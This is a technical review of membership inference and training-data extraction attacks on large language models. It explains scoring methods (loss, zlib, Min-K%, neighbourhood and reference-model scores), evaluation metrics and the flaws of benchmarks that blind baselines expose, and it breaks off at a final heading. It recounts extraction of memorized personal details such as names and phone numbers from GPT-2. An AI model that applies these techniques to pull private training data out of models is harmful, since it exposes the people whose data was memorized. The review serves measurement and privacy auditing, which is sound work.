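# Membership inference and training-data extraction on large pre-trained language models: how to measure them and how well they work

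## What the attacks ask and how language models are pre-trained

A large language model is trained on text that can run to trillions of words, and its developer seldom publishes a list of the sources. Membership inference and training-data extraction are two ways to learn about that text from the trained model. In membership inference, someone who already has a text tests whether it was in the training data. In extraction, someone tries to make the model reproduce training text. Both are called attacks, a term from computer security, but the person running one may be the model's own developer, a rights holder or a researcher checking whether test questions were in the training data. The model being tested is called the target model. A text that was in its training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member.

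### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities along its length:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

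The loss of a text is the average negative logarithm of the same probabilities:

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss (here about 3.2) and ranks texts in the same order.

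Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a program lowers this loss over a very large corpus. The program takes a batch of text, works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the average loss on the batch, and moves all the weights one small step, called an update, in the direction that lowers that loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step, the batch size is the amount of text averaged into one update, and an epoch is one full pass over the training data.

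Most membership tests rely on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its corpus. A member should therefore have a lower loss than it would have had if the developer had left it out, but nobody can measure that counterfactual loss on the target model. A nursery rhyme, for example, has a low loss whether or not this particular copy was in the corpus. Some attacks therefore use a reference model, another model that estimates how well the text would be predicted without, or with, training on it. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, uses many reference models.

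### The size of present-day training runs

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model, as its example. The model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes at four bytes each. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is 1,875 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the 2022 model whose ratio of tokens to parameters became the standard for "compute-optimal" training, used 20 tokens per parameter.

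Llama 3 8B's training corpus of 15 trillion tokens comes to roughly 67 terabytes of text, some 2,000 times the size of the model's weights. This estimate assumes about 4.5 bytes per token, the ratio in the web page pool described in *Olmo 3* (2025), an open training report from the Allen Institute for AI. That pool holds 36.5 terabytes of text and 8.14 trillion tokens. No compression could fit Llama 3 8B's whole corpus into the model word for word. How much a model can hold, called its capacity, has to be measured.

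Batches have grown along with corpora. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) collects the published settings of many models. The table lists some of these settings alongside figures from *Olmo 3* and from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per update |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2020) | 300 billion | 32,000, rising to 3.2 million |
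| Chinchilla 70B (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 million, then 3 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 4 million |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 5.5 trillion | 8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million |

Meta raised the batch size of its largest Llama 3 model from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and used similar recipes for the smaller models. Batch sizes vary a good deal between laboratories, but a text of 1,000 tokens is a very small part of any of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches, it is about one part in 94,000. The whole training run takes about 350,000 updates at that size, and a text that occurs once in the corpus contributes directly to one of them.

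Most text occurs once or nearly once. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 made one epoch over its 5.93 trillion tokens, and its developers stopped the 32-billion-parameter version a little short of one. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) keeps the same training configuration apart from small changes, so these settings are still in use. But an epoch is one pass over the final mix, which itself contains repeats, so a tester also needs to know how often a given text was in the mix. The Olmo team had 137 billion tokens of educational code and put 409 billion into the mix, so the average code file went in about three times. Web pages on mathematics went in about four and a half times. The team also removed exact duplicates, which made up 67% of the filtered web documents, and then included its best web pages more than once. Some of the best material appeared again in a shorter second stage of training.

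### What the attacker has and what counts as success

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game. A model is trained on a set of examples drawn at random from some population. A fair coin toss then decides whether the attacker receives an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker, who also has access to the model, has to guess which it is. Since both kinds of example come from the same population, the attacker can't beat chance using the example alone, and any success rate above one half must come from access to the model. A test on real web text also has to draw members and non-members from the same population, which is difficult. In practice the attacker computes a score for each text, such as the model's loss on it, and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether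 the text is a member.

An extraction attacker may start without any of the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it as the most likely continuation. They kept their prompts short because a model will usually repeat a sentence when told to, so a loose reading of the definition would make every string extractable. They also counted the training documents containing each string, because they considered it a more serious leak to reproduce text from one web page than a software licence that appears on thousands. The attack succeeds if the model outputs text that a search of the training data finds verbatim. Another version, discoverable extraction, gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the true continuation.

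Even when a model's output is confirmed to match a training text, the match may come from general ability. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data. From here on, memorization means information about a specific training text held in the weights beyond what general knowledge of language would predict.

The attacks available depend on the attacker's access to the model. If a chat product returns only text, an attacker can try to extract training data and can compare the model's output with a suspected text, but cannot obtain the loss. An interface that returns token probabilities for submitted text does provide the loss. An attacker who has the weights, which anyone can get for an open-weight model, can compute every probability and inspect the model's internal activations and its gradients (how the loss would change with each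 weight).

Papers label these situations black-box, gray-box and white-box, but the labels are unreliable. Carlini and colleagues' black-box attacker can compute the probability of any sequence. Wu and Cao's 2025 survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, defines a gray-box attacker as one who can query the model and has part of the training data. It defines a white-box attacker as one who has the weights and the entire training set, and who therefore already knows which examples are members. Wu and Cao add that some studies claiming a black-box setting actually use a gray-box one. To judge a result, readers therefore need to know whether the attacker had token probabilities and whether the attacker had known members to calibrate on.

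### Why people run these tests

The first motive for studying these attacks was privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns that the patient has the disease.

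*Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) adds several other reasons to test what a language model was trained on. Developers want to know whether the corpus included questions from a public benchmark, since training on them inflates the model's score. Web crawlers also collect personal information and leaked databases. Copyrighted books and articles raise legal questions, and public code repositories can contain passwords or proprietary functions.

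Unlike these people, a developer auditing a model before release already knows what was in the corpus. The audit measures how much an outsider could find out.

These uses differ in which errors are acceptable, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether a test suits each of them. A publisher who accuses a company of training on one novel needs a test that almost never flags a non-member. Someone estimating what share of a benchmark leaked can accept many wrong answers on individual questions, provided the error rates are known.

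### Two metrics, worked on ten texts

Take five members and five non-members, and sort them by their loss under the target model.

| Loss | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where a higher score means "more likely a member". Here a lower loss is a higher score. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The member at 0.3 beats all five non-members, the one at 2.2 beats four, the one at 2.5 beats three, the one at 3.0 beats one, and the one at 3.4 beats none. That makes 13 wins out of 25, an AUC of 0.52. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1, so by this measure the attack is close to worthless. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the share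 of members caught plotted against the share of non-members wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.)

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is a narrower measure. It is the share of members an attack catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a chosen share of non-members. If one non-member in five may be wrongly flagged, a false-positive rate of 20%, a threshold of 2.3 flags the texts at 0.3, 2.0 and 2.2. Two of these are members, so the true-positive rate is 40%. If no non-members may be flagged, the threshold must be below 2.0, and the attack catches only the member at 0.3, a true-positive rate of 20%.

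That member shows why studies should report both the AUC and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Its loss is far below every other loss in the table, so an attacker could identify it with some confidence, yet it hardly moves the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the losses, so it would be the same if that member's loss were 1.9. When a few texts are badly exposed and the rest are not, the AUC stays near 0.5, but the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate shows the exposure. The baseline for the true-positive rate is the false-positive rate itself, because random guessing at a false-positive rate of 1% catches 1% of members.

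However, measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large sample of non-members. With five non-members, the rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and measuring a rate of 0.1% requires at least a thousand.

Older papers mostly report recall, which is the true-positive rate, and precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are members. At the threshold of 2.3, precision is two in three, but it depends on the proportion of members among the candidates. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, the same test with the same error rates would have a precision of about one in 500.

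### From small classifiers to GPT-2

The idea began in genetics, where, as Wu and Cao recount, Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a given genome was in a database. Shokri and colleagues brought it to classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed classes. They trained between 10 and 100 imitations of each target on data whose membership they knew, then trained a further model to tell the imitations' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members. Against models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 shopping records, the attack reached median accuracies of 94% and 74%, where guessing gives 50%. These were small models with plenty of overfitting, meaning that they did much better on their training data than on new data. One image classifier, trained for up to 100 epochs on 29,540 pictures, got only 20% of new pictures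 right, and the attack's median precision against it was 0.97. Yeom and colleagues then showed that much of this needs no imitations at all. Their attack makes one query and compares the example's loss with the average training loss. Its precision was 0.874 on a 100-class image set, 0.694 on a 10-class one, and 0.505 on handwritten digits, barely better than a coin. They also proved, for a simple attack and a loss that cannot exceed some bound $B$, that

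$$\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{average loss on new data}-\text{average loss on training data}}{B}$$

So overfitting is enough to expose members, but it is not required. They also constructed a training procedure that secretly encodes membership information in a model with almost no gap between the two losses.

Language models looked safe by this reasoning, because their loss on training text was close to their loss on new text. Carlini and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI whose training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. They generated 200,000 samples with each of three prompting methods, ranked them with six membership scores, and examined 1,800 of the top-ranked samples. OpenAI checked these against the training data and found that 604 were memorized, some containing names, phone numbers and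 addresses. For samples generated without a prompt, ranking by GPT-2's perplexity alone found 9 memorized texts in 100, while ranking by perplexity relative to how well an ordinary file compressor shrank the text found 59. About a third of the examined samples were memorized, but these were the attack's best candidates, so the rate doesn't estimate how much of its corpus GPT-2 had memorized. The experiment did show that a model can reproduce particular texts word for word even when its average loss is only slightly lower on training text than on new text.

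Carlini and colleagues disputed the common view that a model trained for a single epoch on deduplicated text would not leak it, but the model they attacked, GPT-2, had trained for about 12 epochs. Even a string from a single web page therefore went through training about a dozen times. GPT-2's corpus was 40 gigabytes, between six and seven times the size of its weights at four bytes each. For Llama 3 8B, that ratio is closer to 2,000, and Olmo 3 made one pass over its corpus. The GPT-2 results leave open whether the attacks still succeed against a model that has trained on most of its text only once.

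## Choosing members and non-members for a fair test

To test whether membership inference works on a model trained on most of its text just once, a researcher needs two sets of texts that differ only in whether they were in the training data. Outsiders can rarely get such sets, and many published success rates come from sets that also differ in other ways.

### The membership game

A fair test follows the game that Yeom and colleagues defined, which runs like this for a language model:

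1. Collect texts from one population, such as news articles from a single month.
2. Pick half of them at random, put that half in the training corpus, and keep the other half out.
3. Train the model.
4. Toss a coin to choose one of the halves, draw a text from it, and have the attacker score it. Repeat many times.

This version uses one model and many texts. *SoK*, a review of the field by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), also describes a version that uses one text and many models, half trained with the text and half without. This second version is rarely affordable for large models.

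The random choice in step 2 ensures that only the model can give the attacker an advantage. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without it. If every training text and no other text opens with the same phrase, an attacker can separate members from non-members almost perfectly without using the model. Any difference between members and non-members other than the training itself is called a distribution shift. An attack that uses only such differences, and not the model, is called a blind baseline.

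Outsiders can't carry out steps 2 and 3, because the developer has already chosen the corpus and trained the model. They commonly use one of two substitutes. A few open corpora come with a held-out split, a random portion that the developers kept out of training, which testers can use as non-members. For other models, testers take members from a source that was probably in the corpus, such as Wikipedia, and non-members from text added to that source after the training cutoff, the date of the newest training text.

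### Texts newer than the training cutoff

WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, uses the second substitute. Its members are excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events from 2023 onward. The training data of any model trained between those dates could include only the first group.

The two groups are easy to tell apart from their text alone. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a rule that finds the latest date mentioned in an excerpt and labels the excerpt a member if that date is before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the rule identified 52.3% of members, while the best published attack, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts but ignores word order, on 80% of the excerpts. When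 tested on the rest, it identified 94.7% of members at the same false-positive rate.

They repeated the exercise on seven more test sets, one of them made of image captions.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Best blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
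| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True-positive rate at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True-positive rate at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True-positive rate at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | True-positive rate at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Three of the margins are under one percentage point and are better read as ties. A tie still undermines a result, because the attack has done no better than a method that does not use the model. The bag-of-words classifier trained on labelled members and non-members, which most attacks do not get, and this may have given it an unfair advantage. But the date rule needed no labelled examples, and it also beat the attack on WikiMIA.

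These test sets cannot show whether the attacks detect membership. An attack based on loss can pick up a date difference even if its designer didn't intend it to. A model trained in 2020 will predict an article about 2023 poorly, because the names and events are new to it, and will predict an older article better even if that article was never in its corpus. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by changing only the non-members. One attack on a 12-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.579 when the member and non-member Wikipedia articles came from the same period, and 0.796 when the non-members came from August 2023 onward.

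Careful matching by date does not always make members and non-members hard to tell apart. The Gutenberg set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the online library later. By then the library had changed the standard text at the front of its files, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". Meeus and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.997. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because of old spellings such as "mediæval". The same classifier scored 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years, and about 0.6 on a set of arXiv abstracts, which rarely contain years but reflect changes in research topics.

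Narrowing the gap in time between members and non-members works better. Meeus and colleagues used arXiv papers from the month before a model's cutoff and the month after it, which lowered the blind AUC to 0.534. The attacks they tried also fell to near chance. This method requires a known cutoff and a source that publishes many documents every month. Some differences remain even between adjacent months. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain its name or a certain conference's formatting tag.

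### WikiMIA's successors

These benchmarks become outdated as models train on newer text, so researchers keep extending them. WikiMIA-24 moved the non-members to 2024. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used it but warned that it probably had the same fault, since only the date boundary had changed. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) confirmed this in *FiMMIA*. They separated WikiMIA-24's members from its non-members with an AUC of 0.999 without using any model, compared with 0.998 for the best reported attack.

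*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduces WikiMIA-25, a benchmark built the same way to test current commercial models. The members are texts about events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members are texts about events from March to September 2025, so the gap has grown from six years to more than eight. Yi and Li compare their attack with ten others, but all ten query a model, so the comparison does not show how well dates and topics alone would separate members from non-members. One existing attack scores an AUC of 0.961 on Pythia-6.9B, and a version of Yi and Li's attack scores 0.902 on GPT-5. Both attacks place known non-members, which here are texts about 2025, in front of the text under test, so they may be measuring how well a text fits with 2025 material. These scores are not evidence of membership inference until an attack clearly beats a blind baseline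 on WikiMIA-25.

Deleting the years only partly fixes the original WikiMIA. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports that doing so cut the AUC of Min-K%++, a widely used attack, from 0.82 to 0.59, and the AUC of the paper's own attack from 0.96 to 0.84. Members and non-members still differ in topic and wording, so the remaining 0.84 cannot be attributed to membership either. The variant WikiMIA-2024 Hard comes closer to a fair test. Emelyanov and colleagues' classifier gets only 0.577 on it, and the best reported attack gets 0.640.

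Researchers still use date-split benchmarks because they have few alternatives for closed models, which is a reason to report a blind baseline alongside the results.

### Non-members that share text with members

Random held-out splits avoid date differences between members and non-members. The Pile, a public corpus from 2020, has a random test portion, and the Pythia models were trained on the rest, so researchers can test attacks on them. Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven sources within the Pile, about what guessing would give.

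Here the problem is the opposite, because members and non-members are too alike. Duan and colleagues measured this by 7-gram overlap, the share of a non-member's runs of seven consecutive words that occur anywhere in the training data. For example, a 200-word text has 194 such runs, and if 63 of them appear in the training data, the overlap is 32.5%. The average overlap was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 39.3% for arXiv, 41.0% for PubMed Central (medical papers), 62.3% for legal texts, 72.8% for generated mathematics exercises and 76.9% for GitHub code. The Pile's creators had already removed test documents that duplicated training documents, so the remaining overlap was the ordinary repetition of quotations, stock phrases, licences and boilerplate code.

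Duan and colleagues suspected that the overlap was hiding a membership signal, so they kept only the non-members with at most 20% overlap, and attack scores rose sharply. The benchmark, MIMIR, comes in this strictly filtered version and a lightly filtered one, which drops non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-grams. Meeus and colleagues later ran their blind classifier on MIMIR. The table compares the classifier's AUC with that of a simple loss attack on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

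| Source | Loss attack, light filter | Blind, light filter | Loss attack, strict filter | Blind, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.574 | 0.539 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.860 |

Most of the rise in attack scores is matched by a rise in the blind scores. The strict filter kept the non-members least like the training data, which created a new distribution shift. GitHub non-members overlap so much with the training data that even the light filter left mainly unusual ones. Duan and colleagues warned that the strict filter departs from the membership game and did not recommend it for benchmarks, but others have used it anyway, including Yi and Li in their MIMIR results. Blind tests also differ in what they detect.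 On MIMIR, *Leak It* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.646 for its bag-of-words test, but its date rule did little better than chance.

Removing duplicates from only one side of the split causes a similar problem, as Wang and colleagues explain. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a corpus. If both copies end up in the training portion, deduplication leaves one. If both end up in the test portion, and the developer checks test documents only against the training data, both remain. The two portions then differ even though the split was random. Only the developer can fix this, by deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it.

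### Better test sets for open models

Wang and colleagues approximated the membership inference game using models that had already been trained. Developers shuffle a corpus before training, so the texts a model has seen by a given point and the texts it has yet to see are random samples of the same material. A tester can take a copy of the model saved at that point and use the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Wang and colleagues did this with Pythia models saved after 97,000 updates, late in their first epoch. Four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, and none of the six attacks tested was significantly better than guessing. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) had earlier built a benchmark by splitting the training of the first OLMo model in the same way, but Wang and colleagues point out that it lacked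 the blind check. The approach requires a public corpus, models saved partway through training and the exact order of the training data.

Das and colleagues also recommend the models of the DataComp-LM project. Its organisers drew random pools from 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained models on filtered versions of them. Running the same filter over text outside a pool yields non-members from the same population as the training data. Jiang et al. (2025), in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, offer ready-made member and non-member sets for Pythia, OLMo and a model of their own, with statistical checks for distribution shifts between the sets that simpler checks miss.

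When there is no random split, a tester can try to match members to non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) started with non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-grams with the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model family, then searched that corpus for members with similar quality scores, dates and word frequencies. A bag-of-words check gave an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, and the best attack reached 0.68. When the members were deliberately mismatched, attack AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

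This is a much better design than a date cutoff, but it has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues chose the members to match the non-members' word frequencies, so a classifier that sees only word frequencies was always likely to fail. The overlap filter, as they describe it, applies only to non-members. Members may therefore contain more text that recurs elsewhere in the corpus, which would lower their loss even if the model had never seen that particular copy. Matching can also miss differences, as it did with the captions in LAION-MI. Its makers matched members and non-members on average, but the non-members' captions had gone through a translation program that never produced certain characters, and a rule based on such characters beat the best attack. Statistical corrections, such as the one in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), can adjust for differences that a tester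 has measured, but not for an unnoticed change in file format.

### When a near-duplicate counts as a member

In the game, every text is either in the corpus or not, but near-duplicates can blur this distinction. Suppose fifty websites print the same news agency story with small edits, and the corpus contains forty-nine of the versions. The fiftieth is a non-member by the exact definition, even though the model has trained on nearly everything in it.

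*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tested non-members whose near-duplicates are in the training data. The experiment continued training copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with and without each 256-token news passage, while the passage's natural near-duplicates stayed in the data. A threshold set on non-members without near-duplicates then labelled some of the left-out passages as members. Standard deduplication doesn't remove this risk, because it usually deletes only pairs above a similarity of 0.8, and 58 of the passages had their closest relative between 0.5 and 0.8. The size of the effect may differ in full pre-training, because the experiment used only a small amount of additional training.

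Duan and colleagues also tested this boundary, but by editing members. They replaced one randomly chosen token with a random one from the vocabulary and applied thresholds that wrongly flag 10% of real non-members. An attack using a reference model flagged under 1% of the edited texts, and the loss attack flagged none. A real non-member was therefore more likely to be flagged as a member than a training text with one token changed. It makes sense that the edit lowered the rate, since the model usually gives a random token a low probability, but the size of the effect is harder to explain. In a text of 250 tokens, even a token with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.055 to the average loss, which is small compared with the usual differences between texts. When they instead substituted words of similar meaning, the reference-model attack flagged 4.0% of the arXiv texts and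 8.2% of the Wikipedia texts, still below the rate for real non-members.

Edited copies of members also make poor non-members for a benchmark. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) looked up how often sentences occur in the training corpora of Pythia and OLMo 2, changed one word in each sentence, and compared the models' losses on the two versions. Loss was lower on the original wording, but by the same margin whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The difference reflects the original writer's better choice of word, but a test that pairs members with edited copies would count it as evidence of membership.

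There are two main ways to define membership more loosely. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) discusses definitions based on shared n-grams, which catch near-duplicates by matching short segments. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) instead counts a sequence as a member if any training sequence of the same length lies within a set distance of it. Under this rule, a text kept out of the corpus is not a valid non-member if the corpus contains a sequence that close to it.

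The right choice depends on what the tester wants to learn. A company worried about a leaked launch date cares about any paraphrase that contains the date. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used the whole book has to exclude famous lines that also appear on other websites. When measuring an attack, it is safest to reserve "member" for texts that were in the corpus, put near-duplicates in a separate group, and report how often the attack flags each group. Removing all near-duplicates would bring back the distribution shift caused by the strict filter.

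### A checklist for published test sets

- **Evidence of membership.** Look for a public corpus in which someone has searched for both the members and the non-members. "Probably in the training data" is a weaker basis.
- **A random split.** Find out what decided which side a text fell on. If it was a date, a website or a quality filter, expect a distribution shift.
- **Equal treatment.** Both sides should have gone through the same collection, formatting, deduplication and shortening, in the same order.
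- **Blind baselines.** The attack should clearly beat several of them on the same texts, both in AUC and in the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.
- **Overlap.** Ask for the n-gram overlap of non-members with the corpus, and of members with the rest of the corpus. If the non-members' overlap is much lower, they are unusual texts.
- **Sample size.** With 1,000 test texts on each side, Wang and colleagues' blind AUCs had a standard error of about 0.013, so an AUC of 0.52 is compatible with guessing.
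- **Number of settings tried.** Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, ran 5,760 experiments per attack, varying the source, text length, way of cutting texts, model and random seed. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52, yet one attack reached 0.92 in one setting. A single high score means little without the others.

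## Attacks that need no newly trained models

The membership attacks that need the least compute score a text using the target model's token probabilities, and some also use a second, already released model. An outsider would naturally try these first, because attacks such as LiRA need many specially trained reference models, and pre-training even one is expensive.

### Five basic scores

Duan and colleagues compared five scores of this kind, and most newer attacks build on these scores. In the forms below, a lower value means the text $x$ is more likely to be a member. $L(x)$ is the target model's loss on $x$.

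The simplest score is the loss itself:

$$S_{\text{loss}}(x)=L(x)$$

The other four scores try to correct for how predictable a text is in the first place.

One correction uses an ordinary compression program, zlib:

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x)=\frac{L(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

Here $\text{zlib}(x)$ is the compressed size of the text in bytes. Repetitive text has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses well, so dividing by $\text{zlib}(x)$ partly offsets its low loss. A text that compresses badly but has a low loss gets a low score. The compressed size grows with length, while the loss is an average per token, so the texts being compared should be about equally long.

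Min-K% ignores the easy tokens. It averages the negative log-probabilities of only the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set written here as $M$:

$$S_{\text{Min-K}}(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Min-K% is based on the idea that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on a text removes some of these outliers. Duan and colleagues set $k$ to 20. A later version, Min-K%++, rescales each token's log-probability using the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities across the vocabulary at that position. *Excess Separability* (2026) traces this version to the observation that training texts are at local peaks of the model's distribution.

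The neighbourhood attack looks for such a peak directly. A second model, BERT in Duan and colleagues' tests, makes $n$ altered copies $\tilde{x}_j$ of the text by replacing about 5% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, and the score compares the original with the copies:

$$S_{\text{nbr}}(x)=L(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(\tilde{x}_j)$$

A model usually assigns higher probability to the writer's own wording than to a substitute, whether or not it trained on the text. The attack therefore works only if this difference in probability is larger for members than for non-members.

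Finally, the attacker can subtract the loss of an off-the-shelf reference model:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x)=L(x)-L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

A text that is easy for every model has a low loss under both, and the subtraction removes what they share.

### Three scores for one sentence

The table gives made-up probabilities from a target model and a reference model for each token in the invented sentence "The ferry to Orsund leaves at 6.40 on weekdays.", with their negative natural logarithms. Each word is one token, and so is the full stop.

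| | The | ferry | to | Orsund | leaves | at | 6.40 | on | weekdays | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Negative log | 2.30 | 6.91 | 1.39 | 3.91 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Reference probability | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Negative log | 2.30 | 6.91 | 1.39 | 6.91 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

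The target's ten values add up to 25.11, so the loss is 2.51. With $k$ at 20, Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens, "ferry" and "6.40", and averages their values, 6.91 and 4.61, to get 5.76. The reference model's loss is 2.97, so the reference score is 2.51 − 2.97 = −0.46.

More than half of the Min-K% score comes from "ferry", to which both models give the same low probability after "The". That word cancels out in the reference score, so the whole −0.46 comes from "Orsund" and "6.40", to which the target gives 20 times and 5 times the reference's probability. We would expect a model trained on this timetable to have learned these details, but it could also have learned them from another page about the same ferry. A negative score also doesn't show membership without something to compare it with, because non-members will have negative scores too if the target is the better model.

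### Duan and colleagues' results on the Pile

Duan and colleagues made the first broad measurement of these attacks on pre-trained language models. They mainly attacked Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, saved after about one epoch of training on a deduplicated version of the Pile. They drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources, and 10,000 of each from the whole Pile. They cut every text to at most 200 words. The non-members came from the Pile's random test portion, after MIMIR's light filter. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model.

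| Source | Loss | Zlib | Min-K% | Neighbourhood | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.497 | 0.559 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.515 | 0.565 |
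| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

Outside GitHub, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on a model of any size. The reference score did best overall, and its AUC on the whole Pile rose with model size, from 0.511 at 70 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion. An AUC of 0.558 makes for a weak test, but it is not a chance result, since the standard error with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members is about 0.004. The light filter may account for part of it.

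GitHub is an exception because even the light filter left mostly unusual code files as non-members, as the blind scores on MIMIR showed. This helped the reference score least, probably because unusual code has a high loss under both models.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the low scores elsewhere. The models were trained for about one pass over a large corpus, which leaves little trace of any one text, and many non-members share passages with members.

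### Why a good reference model is hard to find

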